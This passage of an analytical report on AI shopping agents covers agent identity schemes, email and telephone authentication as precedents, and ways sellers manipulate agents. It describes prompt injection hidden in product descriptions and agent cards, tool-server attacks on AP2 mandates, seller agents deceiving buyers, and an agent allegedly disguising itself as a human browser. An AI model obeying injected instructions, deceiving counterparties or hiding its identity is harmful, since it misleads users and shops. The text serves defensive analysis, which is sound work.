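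1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key for signing and publishes the public key in an online directory.
2. Before the agent opens the grocer's page, it signs the grocer's domain, the time, an expiry time, the key's identifier and the label "web-bot-auth". It should also include a nonce.
3. The agent sends the signature with its request, normally with the address of the directory.
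4. The grocer looks up the public key, and can fetch the directory if it hasn't seen the key before.
5. The grocer checks the signature and the times. If it wants to stop copies, it also checks that the nonce is new.

The signature may turn out to be verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means the grocer couldn't get enough information to decide, perhaps because the directory was offline. Meunier and Major recommend treating an unverified result as one signal among others, since a failed lookup doesn't show the agent is malicious.

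Even a verified signature proves fairly little. The agent must sign either the shop's domain or the full page address, but it doesn't have to sign the contents of its order, so the signature can't replace a mandate, which does cover them. The draft also recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Someone who copied a signature that covered only the domain could reuse it at the same shop until it expired, unless the shop checked nonces.

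Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth and makes the nonce mandatory. The signature applies to one website and one page, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025). A label in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Agents must register, and Visa hosts the directory of their keys. Mastercard does the same for its own scheme, Agent Pay.

A shop can leave the checking of agents' signatures to a company that already screens its traffic. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) lists seven checks that Cloudflare makes for such shops, from finding the signature to verifying it with the registered key. It also describes a planned setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences. This would prevent many wrongful refusals, but it treats registration as evidence of good behaviour. An agent manipulated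 by prompt injection still produces valid signatures, so the shop should keep its limits on how fast any one visitor can place orders.

Under Visa's protocol, the merchant can also learn about the customer. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent sends its intent, data showing whether the customer already has an account with the merchant and, optionally, payment information. If the customer consents, the data can include an email address, phone number or loyalty number. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent, and its draft forbids operators from tying a signing key to an individual.

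### Agent cards describe the other side

A2A's agent cards mainly help a shopping agent learn about an agent it wants to contact, such as a grocer's sales agent. A card is a file at a standard address on the service's website that lists the service's name, its skills and the addresses where other agents can send it work. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the fields for the company behind the service and the card's signature are both optional, so a valid card may not name anyone responsible.

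*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that use agent cards. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that orders go to the wrong server. They can also hide instructions in a card's descriptions, which the shopping agent's language model then reads.

A signature on an agent's card reveals any change made after signing. The signer first puts the card's data into a standard order so that harmless differences in spacing don't invalidate the signature. But an attacker can write a false card and sign it with their own key, so Ghumare advises developers to check the signature and then decide separately whether they trust the organisation that owns the key. A2A has no standard registry to help with that decision. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains. A grocer could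 therefore sign its card and still deal with agents that never check the signature.

### What "Know Your Agent" checks

"Know Your Agent" (KYA) is named after the "Know Your Customer" rules that require banks to check who their customers are. BlockEden.xyz's *Know Your Agent* (2026) counted five incompatible approaches to KYA in April. They also differ in whom they check. RNWY notes that the identity company Trulioo verifies an agent's developer, while its competitor Vouched verifies the human behind the agent. A grocer who hears that an agent has passed a KYA check still needs to ask whom the check verified.

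In KYAPay, from the payments company Skyfire, an issuer checks identities and signs a token with separate entries for the person or organisation, the platform and the agent. The example token in *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) expires after five minutes. The issuer must keep records that link each token to the checks behind it, which would help in a later dispute. It can't issue a payment token for anyone it hasn't verified, so KYAPay doesn't allow anonymous payment.

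An ordinary KYAPay token works for whoever holds it. A thief who copied the grocery agent's token could present it to the same grocer until it expired. Agarwal, Jones and Thumma (2026), in *Using KYAPay Tokens*, plan to fix this by putting the agent's public key in the token and having the agent sign every request. Both parts are necessary because a request signature proves that the sender controls a key but doesn't show whose key it is.

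Another scheme, KYA-OS, aims to let companies verify each other's agents without arranging it beforehand. Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes three levels of conformance, with support for withdrawing an agent's permission beginning only at the second. Without knowing the level, a company can't tell whether a system that supports KYA-OS can withdraw an agent's permission.

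| Scheme | Which software? | Which company? | Which user? | Does it behave well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Only if each agent has its own key | Yes, if the shop knows who owns the key | No | No |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, if registered | Yes, through Visa's registry | Sometimes, with the user's consent | Only through Visa's vetting in advance |
| Signed A2A card | Yes, for the service that publishes it | Only if the reader knows the signer | No | No |
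| KYAPay | Yes | Yes | Yes, under a pseudonym by default | No |

All of these schemes depend on the original identity check. Prove, which sells such checks, warns that a chain of signatures starting from a fraudulent identity can make a criminal look trustworthy. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right that later signatures can't correct a false identity.

None of the schemes shows that an agent is behaving well at the moment of purchase. Visa bought BioCatch, which analyses how people use their devices, for $2.4 billion in August 2026. Forkast interprets the acquisition as a sign that the market is moving from checking fixed identities towards checking behaviour.

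### Sender authentication in email

Email shows how slowly an optional identity safeguard can spread. Its delivery protocol, SMTP, dates from 1982 and lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. This caused little trouble on a small research network, but it later let criminals send messages that appeared to come from banks.

Engineers added safeguards to email in stages. SPF, from the mid-2000s, lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server compares the sender with that list. But SPF checks a return address that readers rarely see, and it often fails when someone forwards a message. DKIM, which became a standard in 2007, adds a signature to each message, which the receiving server verifies with a public key from the domain's records. The signature usually survives forwarding, but a criminal could sign with their own domain and still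 put a bank's address in the "From" line.

DMARC closed that gap in 2012. It requires the domain that passes SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can also ask receiving servers to refuse messages that fail, send them to the spam folder or take no action. Agent protocols need a similar rule, because a valid signature from an unknown company shouldn't let its agent use a famous company's name.

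Many domain owners didn't adopt DMARC, partly because strict settings could block legitimate mail. In 2014, Yahoo told other providers to reject messages from its addresses that failed DMARC checks. This disrupted mailing lists because they often alter messages slightly before passing them on.

From February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo required bulk senders to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google applied this rule to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, while smaller senders needed only SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail and keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in 2025.

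Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the change, and that senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. These figures are good evidence that a powerful recipient can make senders adopt a standard, but much weaker evidence that spam fell, because a spammer with their own domain can pass all three checks. The DMARC rule was also easy to satisfy, since domain owners could comply even if they asked receivers to take no action. Gmail and Yahoo also needed the complaint limit because authentication doesn't measure whether people want the mail.

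### Signed caller identity on the telephone

American phone companies had the same problem with robocalls, automated calls that often displayed a false number. They responded with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards under which the caller's phone company signs the number and the recipient's company checks the signature. Congress ordered its adoption in 2019. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 30, 2021, and gave many smaller ones more time.

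The signature includes one of three ratings. An A means the phone company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't confirm that right. A C means it is passing on a call from elsewhere and can't vouch for the caller.

The volume of robocalls barely changed. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024. Those totals include calls people want, such as pharmacy reminders. But robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell from 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to 1.1 million in 2024. Caller signatures may have helped, but regulators were also pursuing the phone companies that carried illegal calls, and spam filters were improving.

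Older telephone equipment can't carry the signatures, so many calls lose them on the way. Even a complete system would let through plenty of unwanted calls, because a persistent salesperson can be entitled to use the number displayed.

The signer may also be wrong. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with an A rating without properly checking the caller's right to use that number, and it later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

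A company that vouches for shopping agents could make the same mistake, so someone needs the power to punish careless signing. The FCC can remove a phone company from a national database, and other companies must then refuse its calls. Card networks could similarly use their rules against a platform that registers agents without checking who runs them.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

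Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every agent needs lasting, verifiable proof of what it is and who deployed it. A common format for that proof would spare shops from building a separate check for each agent company. It could also reduce contradictory decisions within a shop, whose bot filter and fraud system may now reach opposite conclusions about the same request, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

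Signed requests also work on ordinary web pages. An agent such as Muse, which fills in a shop's usual forms, could sign its requests even if the shop had never implemented a checkout protocol.

An agent has less reason to identify itself if the shop will then turn it away. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the shopping agent in its Comet browser disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome user. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. Since February 2026, eBay's terms have banned buying agents that lack its permission. A shop may ban agents for a good reason, such as protecting limited stock from resellers, or simply because it wants customers to use its own assistant. In either case, agents that identify themselves are easier to block than disguised ones. Identification will therefore spread faster if it brings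 agents some benefit, such as fewer challenges at checkout.

Shops don't need to check agent signatures to start selling to agents. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* puts these checks at the second of its three levels, while the basic level covers finding products and completing a checkout.

#### Privacy

Requiring a user's identity could let companies track a household from shop to shop. KYAPay limits this by giving the user a different identifier at each shop. A shop may receive a name or email address only if it needs one for the task and the user has authorised sharing it. A grocer needs a name and address to deliver the $74 basket, but not to show the price of coffee, so a specification shouldn't require a user's identity for browsing.

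This protection makes repeat offenders harder to recognise. KYAPay also changes the user's identifier when they switch to another agent platform. If the grocer bans someone for false refund claims, that person can return through a different platform and look like a new customer. Only the issuer can connect the two identifiers. That seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the issuer answers well-founded reports of fraud.

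People who run their own agents can end up identifying themselves. Web Bot Auth's draft says that a key should represent a role, company or automated service, but if an agent has only one user, its key identifies that person in practice. Replacing the key regularly won't help much if every request points to a directory on the same personal website. According to BlockEden.xyz, World's AgentKit lets an agent prove that a unique human stands behind it without naming that person. A shop could use such a proof to limit each person to one discount, but it still wouldn't know whom to pursue after a fraud.

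#### Who keeps the list

Whoever approves agents can also exclude them. If a shop admits only agents in Visa's registry, Visa gains considerable influence over which developers can reach the shop's customers. Visa has a legitimate reason to vet agents that use its cards, but it could also use the registry to keep out an agent that steers users towards cheaper bank transfers. Meunier and Major recognise that a neutral public list wouldn't solve this problem, because someone would have to decide who could join it.

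Web Bot Auth leaves more room for newcomers than a single registry does. Any developer with a website can publish a key, and a shop can judge the agent by its record. But a shop can still refuse an agent it recognizes. If most shops accept only agents on the card networks' lists, a small developer may have to pass separate checks for Visa, Mastercard and American Express before it can compete. Without any checks, though, a fraudster could create hundreds of new identities to win agents' business.

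A payment specification should therefore require a common signature format for agents that claim an identity, and require verifiers to reject invalid signatures. It should let a shop accept approvals from several organisations, and keep the user's identity separate and optional until a purchase needs it. Card networks can decide whom they vouch for, and each shop can decide whom to serve. Networks could apply stricter checks above a volume threshold, as email providers do. A developer whose agent places a dozen grocery orders a week could start with a published key and low spending limits, while a platform that places thousands a day would have to pass a full company check.

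## Manipulation of the agent before it pays

A well-known agent shopping for a real customer can still buy the wrong thing if someone misleads it first. An order for an unwanted $60 gift hamper, for example, passes every signature and limit check because these checks compare the order with the mandate, not with what the user would have chosen.

A user who approves each order would probably notice a hamper in the basket. They would be less likely to notice that the agent had picked a $12 bag of coffee over an equally good one at $10, because the approval screen doesn't show the offers the agent rejected.

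Sellers can mislead an agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads, by writing listings that suit its habits, or by having their own agent pressure or deceive it in a negotiation.

### Instructions hidden in product text

A language model receives its user's request and a shop's product page as one stream of text, and it has to identify which sentences to treat as instructions. Prompt injection exploits errors in this step.

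Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this kind of manipulation on version 0.1 of AP2. They built a shopping system of four agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten runs with honest product descriptions, the system never ranked an irrelevant product first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description, and that product ranked first in all ten runs. In six of them, the result clearly contradicted the user's request.

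Ten runs is a small sample, since even an attack that works 70% of the time would occasionally succeed in all ten. The test also covered only one request and one model, which is now old. It measured rankings, not purchases, and the user still had to approve the cart. But the attack required only writing a product description, which every seller can do.

In a second test, a dishonest customer persuaded the system to reveal another customer's data in two of ten runs. That failure is easier to fix, because ordinary code can check who is logged in before it releases account data, and the customer's wording can't change the result. No similar check exists for the ranking, because no database records which shoes suit the user best.

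### Threats to AP2 version 0.2

Version 0.2 lets agents buy while the user is away, so there may be nobody to look at the cart. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built a testbed with five ways of arranging the companies' systems. In the simplest, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent. The others:

- give each side its own tool server, a service that agents call for things like stock levels and price quotes
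- divide each side's work among several agents
- put a marketplace in front of many shops
- let both sides use the same tool server.

Sharing a tool server means that one corrupted service can mislead the buyer and the seller in the same purchase.

The researchers catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one arrangement. To get each rating, they averaged two scores out of ten, one for the severity of the flaw and one for features that make agents riskier, such as autonomy and tool use. They then subtracted 3% because the attacks have been demonstrated but are not yet known from real deployments. Misleading text that reaches the agent before signing scored 8.3 and 6.5, which gives a rating of 7.2, just above the threshold of 7. The researchers assumed no safeguards beyond AP2's own rules and did not estimate how often attacks would happen. Their method is at least consistent,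 since eight outside experts who applied the same scoring rules reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings.

In one demonstration, several small failures combine. A user asks for one camera at no more than $50. A software update has loosened the instructions of the agent that compares mandates with requests. The shop claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authority for $80, and its quoting tool returns a price range but no payee. The shopping agent therefore drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The extra $30 appears on the approval screen as headroom, the user signs, and the shop later charges $80.

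The screen hid nothing in this case. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen refuse any maximum above the user's own limit. The user has to enter that limit directly on the trusted surface, because a manipulated agent that passes it on can change both the limit and the maximum.

The table lists the eight threats, with the main remedy for each and the party best placed to apply it.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Who can apply it |
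|---|---|---|
| A shop's text influences the limits in a mandate | Record where text came from, and never treat a shop's text as permission | Agent developer, with shared labels from the specification |
| A tool's reply widens or drops a limit | Fix the format of replies; show the exact maximum and any missing restriction before signing | Specification and trusted surface |
| An update loosens the instructions of the agent that checks consent | Review and version every change; enforce the rule in ordinary code | Agent developer |
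| A look-alike tool answers a request | Tie each tool's name to one server | Tool protocol and agent developer |
| A merchant uses tools reserved for another role | Sign every call with the caller's identity and role | Tool protocol |
| The agent accepts an older, weaker version of AP2 | Require an exact match and stop if it fails | Specification |
| The agent supplies its own reassuring fraud data | Accept only signed data from an authorised source | Specification |
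| A credential provider mixes up the records of different shops | Separate each shop's records and keys | Credential provider |

Misleading a model is the main problem only in the first three rows. The other five are closer to familiar software faults, and firm rules can prevent them. AP2 could forbid the downgrade to an older version, but no rule can ensure that a developer reviews a change to an agent's instructions. Aviv and colleagues also argue that some remedies have to become requirements in A2A and MCP, because checking the finished mandate can't repair an earlier corrupted exchange.

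### Listings written for agents

A seller can also influence which product an agent chooses without giving it instructions. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products at a time and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

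The researchers then had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but some of the others raised the share by up to 23.6 points. Such rewriting would be hard to call fraud, and shops already write for search engines in much the same way.

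Structured product feeds, which checkout protocols rely on, don't remove these biases. When the models received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, they still favoured certain positions, and telling them to ignore position barely helped. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. A specification that corrected for one model's biases could therefore be wrong after the next update.

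Sellers can also pretend to be several companies. Li and colleagues, who studied replay and early delivery in x402, also studied how agents choose a paid service from a catalogue. They ran 180 queries across 12 categories in a simulated search that returned up to ten candidates, and had three models choose among them. MiniMax-M2.7 chose a single server with a carefully written listing 71.8% of the time, GPT-5.3 did so 69.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 68.8% of the time.

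The main results don't include the same server with a plain description, so it isn't clear how much the wording contributed to those figures. Random choice from ten candidates would have picked that server 10% of the time.

In a separate test, one added listing with realistic details won 27.5% of choices on average, and five listings under false identities together won 60.2%. If all five reached a shortlist of ten, random choice would pick one of them half the time, so much of the increase probably came from crowding out honest sellers. The five won about 16% of choices among cryptocurrency services, where competition was strong, and 93.3% among document services.

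In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more models would pay for a product when its listing included a persuasive sentence. They showed models two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. Six types of wording each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price premiums they could support ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, so how often a listing wins doesn't show how much the wording costs the buyer. At 21.4%, an agent would be as likely to buy a $12.14 bag of coffee as an equivalent one for $10.

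Some of these sentences contain useful information. A shopper might reasonably pay more for a product that 10,000 customers have chosen, if the claim is true. But the models also paid a large premium for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", even though both sentences state the same fact. The researchers ran their full set of tests only on GPT-4o, so the exact premiums may not apply to current models.

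### Steering by the marketplace itself

Newer models resist steering better, but they still fail often. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine simulated marketplaces, each in two versions with the same products and prices. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, preselected extras and costs that appear late, but stated no false facts. Across five model families, agents bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of runs on the neutral version and 17.3% on the version with sales techniques.

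The strongest model in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the general store, with all eight techniques in use, a high reasoning setting raised its score from 51.7% to 90.0%, but those tasks had only about 70 products each. With 2,112 products, the same model on the high setting scored 90% in the neutral version but failed all 50 attempts in the manipulated version. In each failed attempt, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product.

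Using all eight techniques at once makes this a stress test, not an estimate of how agents perform in real shops. Even so, sponsored placement alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 100% to 63.3% on the low setting. Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" tag made models slightly less likely to choose a product, but advertisers pay mainly for the position. When the CAVEAT researchers moved a worse product into a sponsored slot near the top, purchases of it rose from none to 48 out of 60. A rule that only required labels on advertisements would therefore do little for the user.

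A specification could do more about costs that are revealed late. When this was the only manipulation technique used, a smaller GPT-5.6 model bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs. In every case, the search results had shown the price of a basic version, and the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. AP2's signed total comes too late to help, because the agent has already chosen by then. Requiring product feeds to include a field for the full price would let agents compare offers on that price from the start.

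### Bargaining with a seller's agent

A seller's agent can answer objections and change its offer, which a product page can't do. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

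All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. A shop facing such agents would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices. The marketplace could reduce the advantage of replying quickly by collecting offers for a few seconds and delivering them together, a delay that wouldn't inconvenience a grocery shopper.

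A seller's agent may also misrepresent what a fair price is. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller's agent that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". An $80 spending limit would not stop a buyer's agent from overpaying by 66 cents. The study also found that AI bargainers don't exploit private information as fully as game theory predicts, so its results may understate what better bargainers could do.

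Warning a buyer's agent that a seller is hiding something doesn't always prevent a bad deal. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) gave a seller's agent a used car to sell, with a defect that the buyer's agent didn't know about. A third agent compared the seller's internal reasoning with its messages and alerted the buyer when the seller concealed something. The alerts made buyers walk away more often, but weaker models still often accepted bad deals. The method also needs access to the seller's reasoning, which an independent shop has no reason to provide.

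For ordinary shopping, it would be more practical to make sellers put their claims in writing. If a shop's agent says the coffee is organic or the user can return the hamper, the signed checkout should include that claim. The buyer's agent can then ignore any promise the shop won't sign. Signed claims would make a lie much easier to prove, though they wouldn't reveal a defect the seller never mentions.

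### What a specification can limit and label

A specification can define labels for where text came from, in addition to the signed limits that cap what a manipulated agent can spend. A product page may combine the shop's own description with a stranger's review and a paid advertisement, and an agent that receives them as one block can't easily treat them differently. Labels allow ordinary code to apply rules, for example that a shop's text may provide a price but may never raise a spending limit. Even with labels, a model may still treat a false review as true.

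The labels have to mean the same thing everywhere, which is a good reason to standardise them. The rules for using them will change as models and attacks change, so the agent's developer should set those rules. A shop could mislabel an advertisement as a review. Signing the labels would help hold the shop responsible, but someone would still have to investigate.

AP2 already requires the trusted surface to show what the user is signing. It could also show one or two of the rejected offers, so the user sees the $10 coffee beside the $12 one. But the agent would probably have to supply those offers, and a manipulated agent could leave out the best one.

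Aviv and colleagues go further and suggest that protocols tie a mandate to the relevant information the agent used to prepare it. The agent's company could, for instance, keep the offers the agent compared and put a hash of them in the mandate. An investigator could then see whether the agent had ignored a cheaper product or followed an injected instruction. The record would also reveal what the household searched for, so the company should disclose it only in a dispute.

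### Separating the reader from the money

The agent's developer can do the most to prevent manipulation, because only the agent sees both the user's request and the shop's text. In one sound design, a model that can't pay reads web pages and fills in a fixed form with the product ID, price, size and delivery date. Ordinary code compares the form with the user's limits, and a separate component that never reads the page holds the signing key. If a page contains hidden instructions to send money to another account, they have no effect, because the form has no field for an account.

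Debi and colleagues also recommend checks outside the model, along with filters that look for injected instructions before the model reads the text. Filters are worth having, but a seller can keep rewording a description until it gets through. They also do little against a true sentence that happens to exploit a model's habits.

Separation protects the user's money better than the choice of product. If a page misleads the reading model into rating the hamper as the best match, the model will fill in the form correctly but for the wrong product. The agent also needs a better way of deciding, and the CAVEAT researchers tested one. Before browsing, their agent writes down the user's requirements and stated priorities, which then stay fixed. Before buying, it can use a tool to check whether it has searched widely enough and whether any missing fact could change the decision.

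| Test with steering switched on | Ordinary agent | Same advice as written instructions | Fixed requirements and final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General store, GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Over 2,000 products, GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

Written advice made the agent work almost as long as the full method did but helped it much less in finding the best product, so the method's structure seems to matter more than the extra effort. In the larger store, the agent bought the best product 66.7% of the time with the final check alone and 6.7% of the time with the fixed requirements alone.

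Writing the requirements down is still worthwhile, because agents sometimes assume priorities the user didn't state. When a request gave two preferences equal weight, GPT-5.6 Sol usually favoured the one mentioned first. A household that asked for "cheap, organic vegetables" might get different groceries from one that asked for "organic, cheap vegetables".

The full method took 2.6 times as long as the ordinary agent. The delay hardly matters for a weekly grocery order, but it might for concert tickets. The method also needs a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, reached only 4.2% with the method, and 22.9% after extra training. People who run small models on their own computers for privacy may therefore get much less protection from manipulation.

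Companies will keep changing these methods, so writing one into a payment specification would be a mistake. A platform could instead publish how its agent performs on steering tests after each update. These tests should measure the agent's final choice. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which measures how manipulated web pages affect recommendations, counts an endorsement even when the agent adds a generic caveat. That makes sense for shopping too, because a caveat doesn't help someone whose agent has already bought the product.

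### Vetting sellers

A marketplace can stop some manipulation before it reaches any agent. Li and colleagues recommend that x402 catalogues check sellers' claims, reject listings that look like prompt injection, make it harder to register many identities, and keep any one provider from dominating a shortlist. The last measure may be the most urgent. In April 2026, a single web domain accounted for 77.5% of the 13,760 services in a live registry they examined. This shows how easily one company can fill a catalogue, though it isn't evidence of fraud, since a company can honestly offer thousands of services.

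A marketplace can also see patterns that no single buyer can, such as five supposedly different coffee sellers sharing a bank account, or a description that suddenly starts bringing in far more orders from agents than from people. The user's list of approved shops already provides some of this vetting, but it works less well when an approved shop is itself a marketplace, because approving it lets in all of its sellers.

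Strict vetting disadvantages honest newcomers. A small roaster with no sales history would rank below established brands if the marketplace relied heavily on reputation. A refundable deposit or a cap on early sales would deter false identities without requiring a long record. Each marketplace can choose its own approach, because agents and wallets don't need to interpret these rules the same way.

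### When the platform earns from the shop

Vetting and better decisions both depend on a platform that wants the user to get a good deal. But the company that runs the agent may earn a commission on each sale or charge shops for placement. It can then instruct the agent to prefer shops that pay, without anyone hacking it.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a study of how AI platforms might combine advertising with subscriptions, gives the example of a sponsored comparison that favours a product less suited to the user. It also notes that the abilities that make an assistant useful can make its advertising more valuable. In an experiment the study cites, advertising disclosures made users see the AI as less neutral and trust it less. That reaction seems healthy, but it gives platforms a reason to make disclosures hard to notice.

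A platform could also sell endorsements. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a seller with an "Overall Pick" badge could raise its price by 65% to 138%, depending on the model, without losing sales. Honestly awarded badges help agents choose, but agents would still treat a badge as independent advice if the marketplace had sold it.

Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that had been given a reason to recommend sponsored products. A request of about thirty tokens from the user removed the resulting bias in all twelve, although the paper identifies harmful sponsored products as a problem that user education doesn't solve. A platform could make such a request the default, but it could also train its model to disregard one, so the result is less reassuring when the platform is the source of the bias.

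Outsiders can look for bias by running the same request with and without a commission and comparing the agent's choices. *TourMart* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind for AI travel agents. A regulator or card network could require such audits of large platforms, because a platform that profits from the bias has little reason to test for it.

Charging every shop the same commission is less harmful than varying it, because the agent gains nothing by choosing one participating shop over another. But a percentage fee still rewards larger orders, and any fee favours shops that pay over shops that don't. Charging the user a subscription avoids the direct conflict, as long as the platform doesn't also take money from shops. Network rules could require platforms to keep advertising contracts away from the team that trains the agent, but only an audit would show whether the separation had worked.

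### Could a field certify a good choice?

None of the obvious candidates is suitable to sign a statement in the mandate that the purchase served the user's interests. A manipulated agent would sign a false statement in good faith. The merchant wants the sale, and the platform may be earning a commission. An independent auditor would need to know the household's tastes and the offers available at the time, which would cost far more than a small purchase such as a bag of coffee and reveal a good deal about the household.

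The harder problem is that there is often no correct answer to certify. CAVEAT could score its agents because each task had exactly one best product by design. But a user buying real groceries might prefer the $12 coffee for its taste, or might have said "cheap" without meaning the cheapest.

A protocol can certify narrower claims. If five approved shops sign their prices for the same 500-gram bag of coffee, any verifier can confirm that the agent chose the lowest. The verifier can't confirm that the agent asked every approved shop unless each shop signs either a price or a statement that it has none. This works only when the user's wish can be written as a rule that software can test.

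A general certificate could also harm the user. If the household complained about the hamper, the shop could point to a signed statement that the hamper was a good choice. British rules recognise that someone can approve a payment and still be the victim of a scam, but such a certificate would make that argument harder for users to win.

The specification should instead have fields for claims that affect the choice and that somebody could later prove false. It could require the platform to state any commission or placement fee on the order, and the trusted surface to show it beside the price. For the hamper, the user might see "$60, of which the shop pays your assistant's company $6". The user could decide whether to trust the recommendation, and an auditor could compare the $6 with the platform's accounts.

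## Detecting fraud, holding payments and withdrawing authority

A merchant can check a signature or an $80 limit by looking at a single order, but to detect fraud, a company usually has to compare many orders. A household's first $40 order from a coffee shop is unremarkable. But if 200 households' agents all place their first order at that shop within an hour, a criminal may have found a way to control the agents, even though every order has a valid mandate.

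Fraud detection produces a probability, not a yes or no. Suppose one in 1,000 agent orders is fraudulent, and a bank's model catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 2% of honest orders. Out of 100,000 orders, it flags 90 fraudulent ones and 1,998 honest ones, so about 96% of the orders it flags are honest. A bank can accept that many false alarms if a flag leads to a quick question on the customer's phone, but not if it cancels the card.

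Criminals change their methods once a model starts to catch them, so banks have to keep changing their models. Commonwealth Bank of Australia took three months to develop an AI system that spots new types of fraud and helps build defences against them, according to CommBank (2026). AP2 took about seven months to go from announcement to version 0.2, and shops and wallets then had to update their software.

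### What each company can see

| Company | What it sees | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | One customer's card spending at every shop | The items, and what the user asked for |
| Card network | Cards from many issuers at many shops | The basket, and payments on other rails |
| Merchant | The basket, the delivery address and the visit to its site | The customer's purchases elsewhere |
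| Agent platform | The request, the pages the agent read and the offers it rejected, for all its users | Most of the fraud that customers report to their banks |

Mehta concludes in *Agentic commerce needs a trust layer no one owns* that no single company sees enough of an agent's behaviour to judge it. Mehta, who works for the payment processor Worldpay, proposes shared infrastructure instead of better private models.

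The Green Sheet reports that Ask Silver, a British scam-detection service, found sites impersonating established retailers among ChatGPT's recommended shopping results. The platform can remove such a site from everyone's results, but a customer whose order never arrives will probably complain to the bank. Unless the bank passes the complaint on, the platform may keep sending customers to the site.

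### Honest agents that look like thieves

Merchants have long used device details, mouse movements and the path a visitor takes through a site to tell customers from criminals. Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose costly blind spot in fraud prevention* reports a warning from Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services to merchants, that fraud checks based on these signals may mistake legitimate agents for hostile bots. An agent may fill in a form in under a second without moving a mouse. If it runs on its platform's servers, thousands of customers' cards may also appear to come from one place, as they would if a thief were testing stolen card numbers.

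If the bank's model flagged 10% of honest orders instead of 2%, it would stop 9,990 honest orders to catch the same 90 fraudulent ones. A new version of a popular agent could also change overnight how millions of customers shop, and a model trained on last week's orders might flag the change as an attack.

Known agents still need fraud checks, because a thief can use one too. Visa's *Agentic Commerce Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that posts mentioning "AI Agent" in underground forums rose by more than 450% in six months. This is weak evidence of actual fraud, because nearly everyone was talking more about AI agents at the time.

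Banks and shops need to retrain their fraud models on agents' orders and compare each agent with similar agents instead of with people. They can do this only if they know which past orders came from agents.

### The six banks' warning

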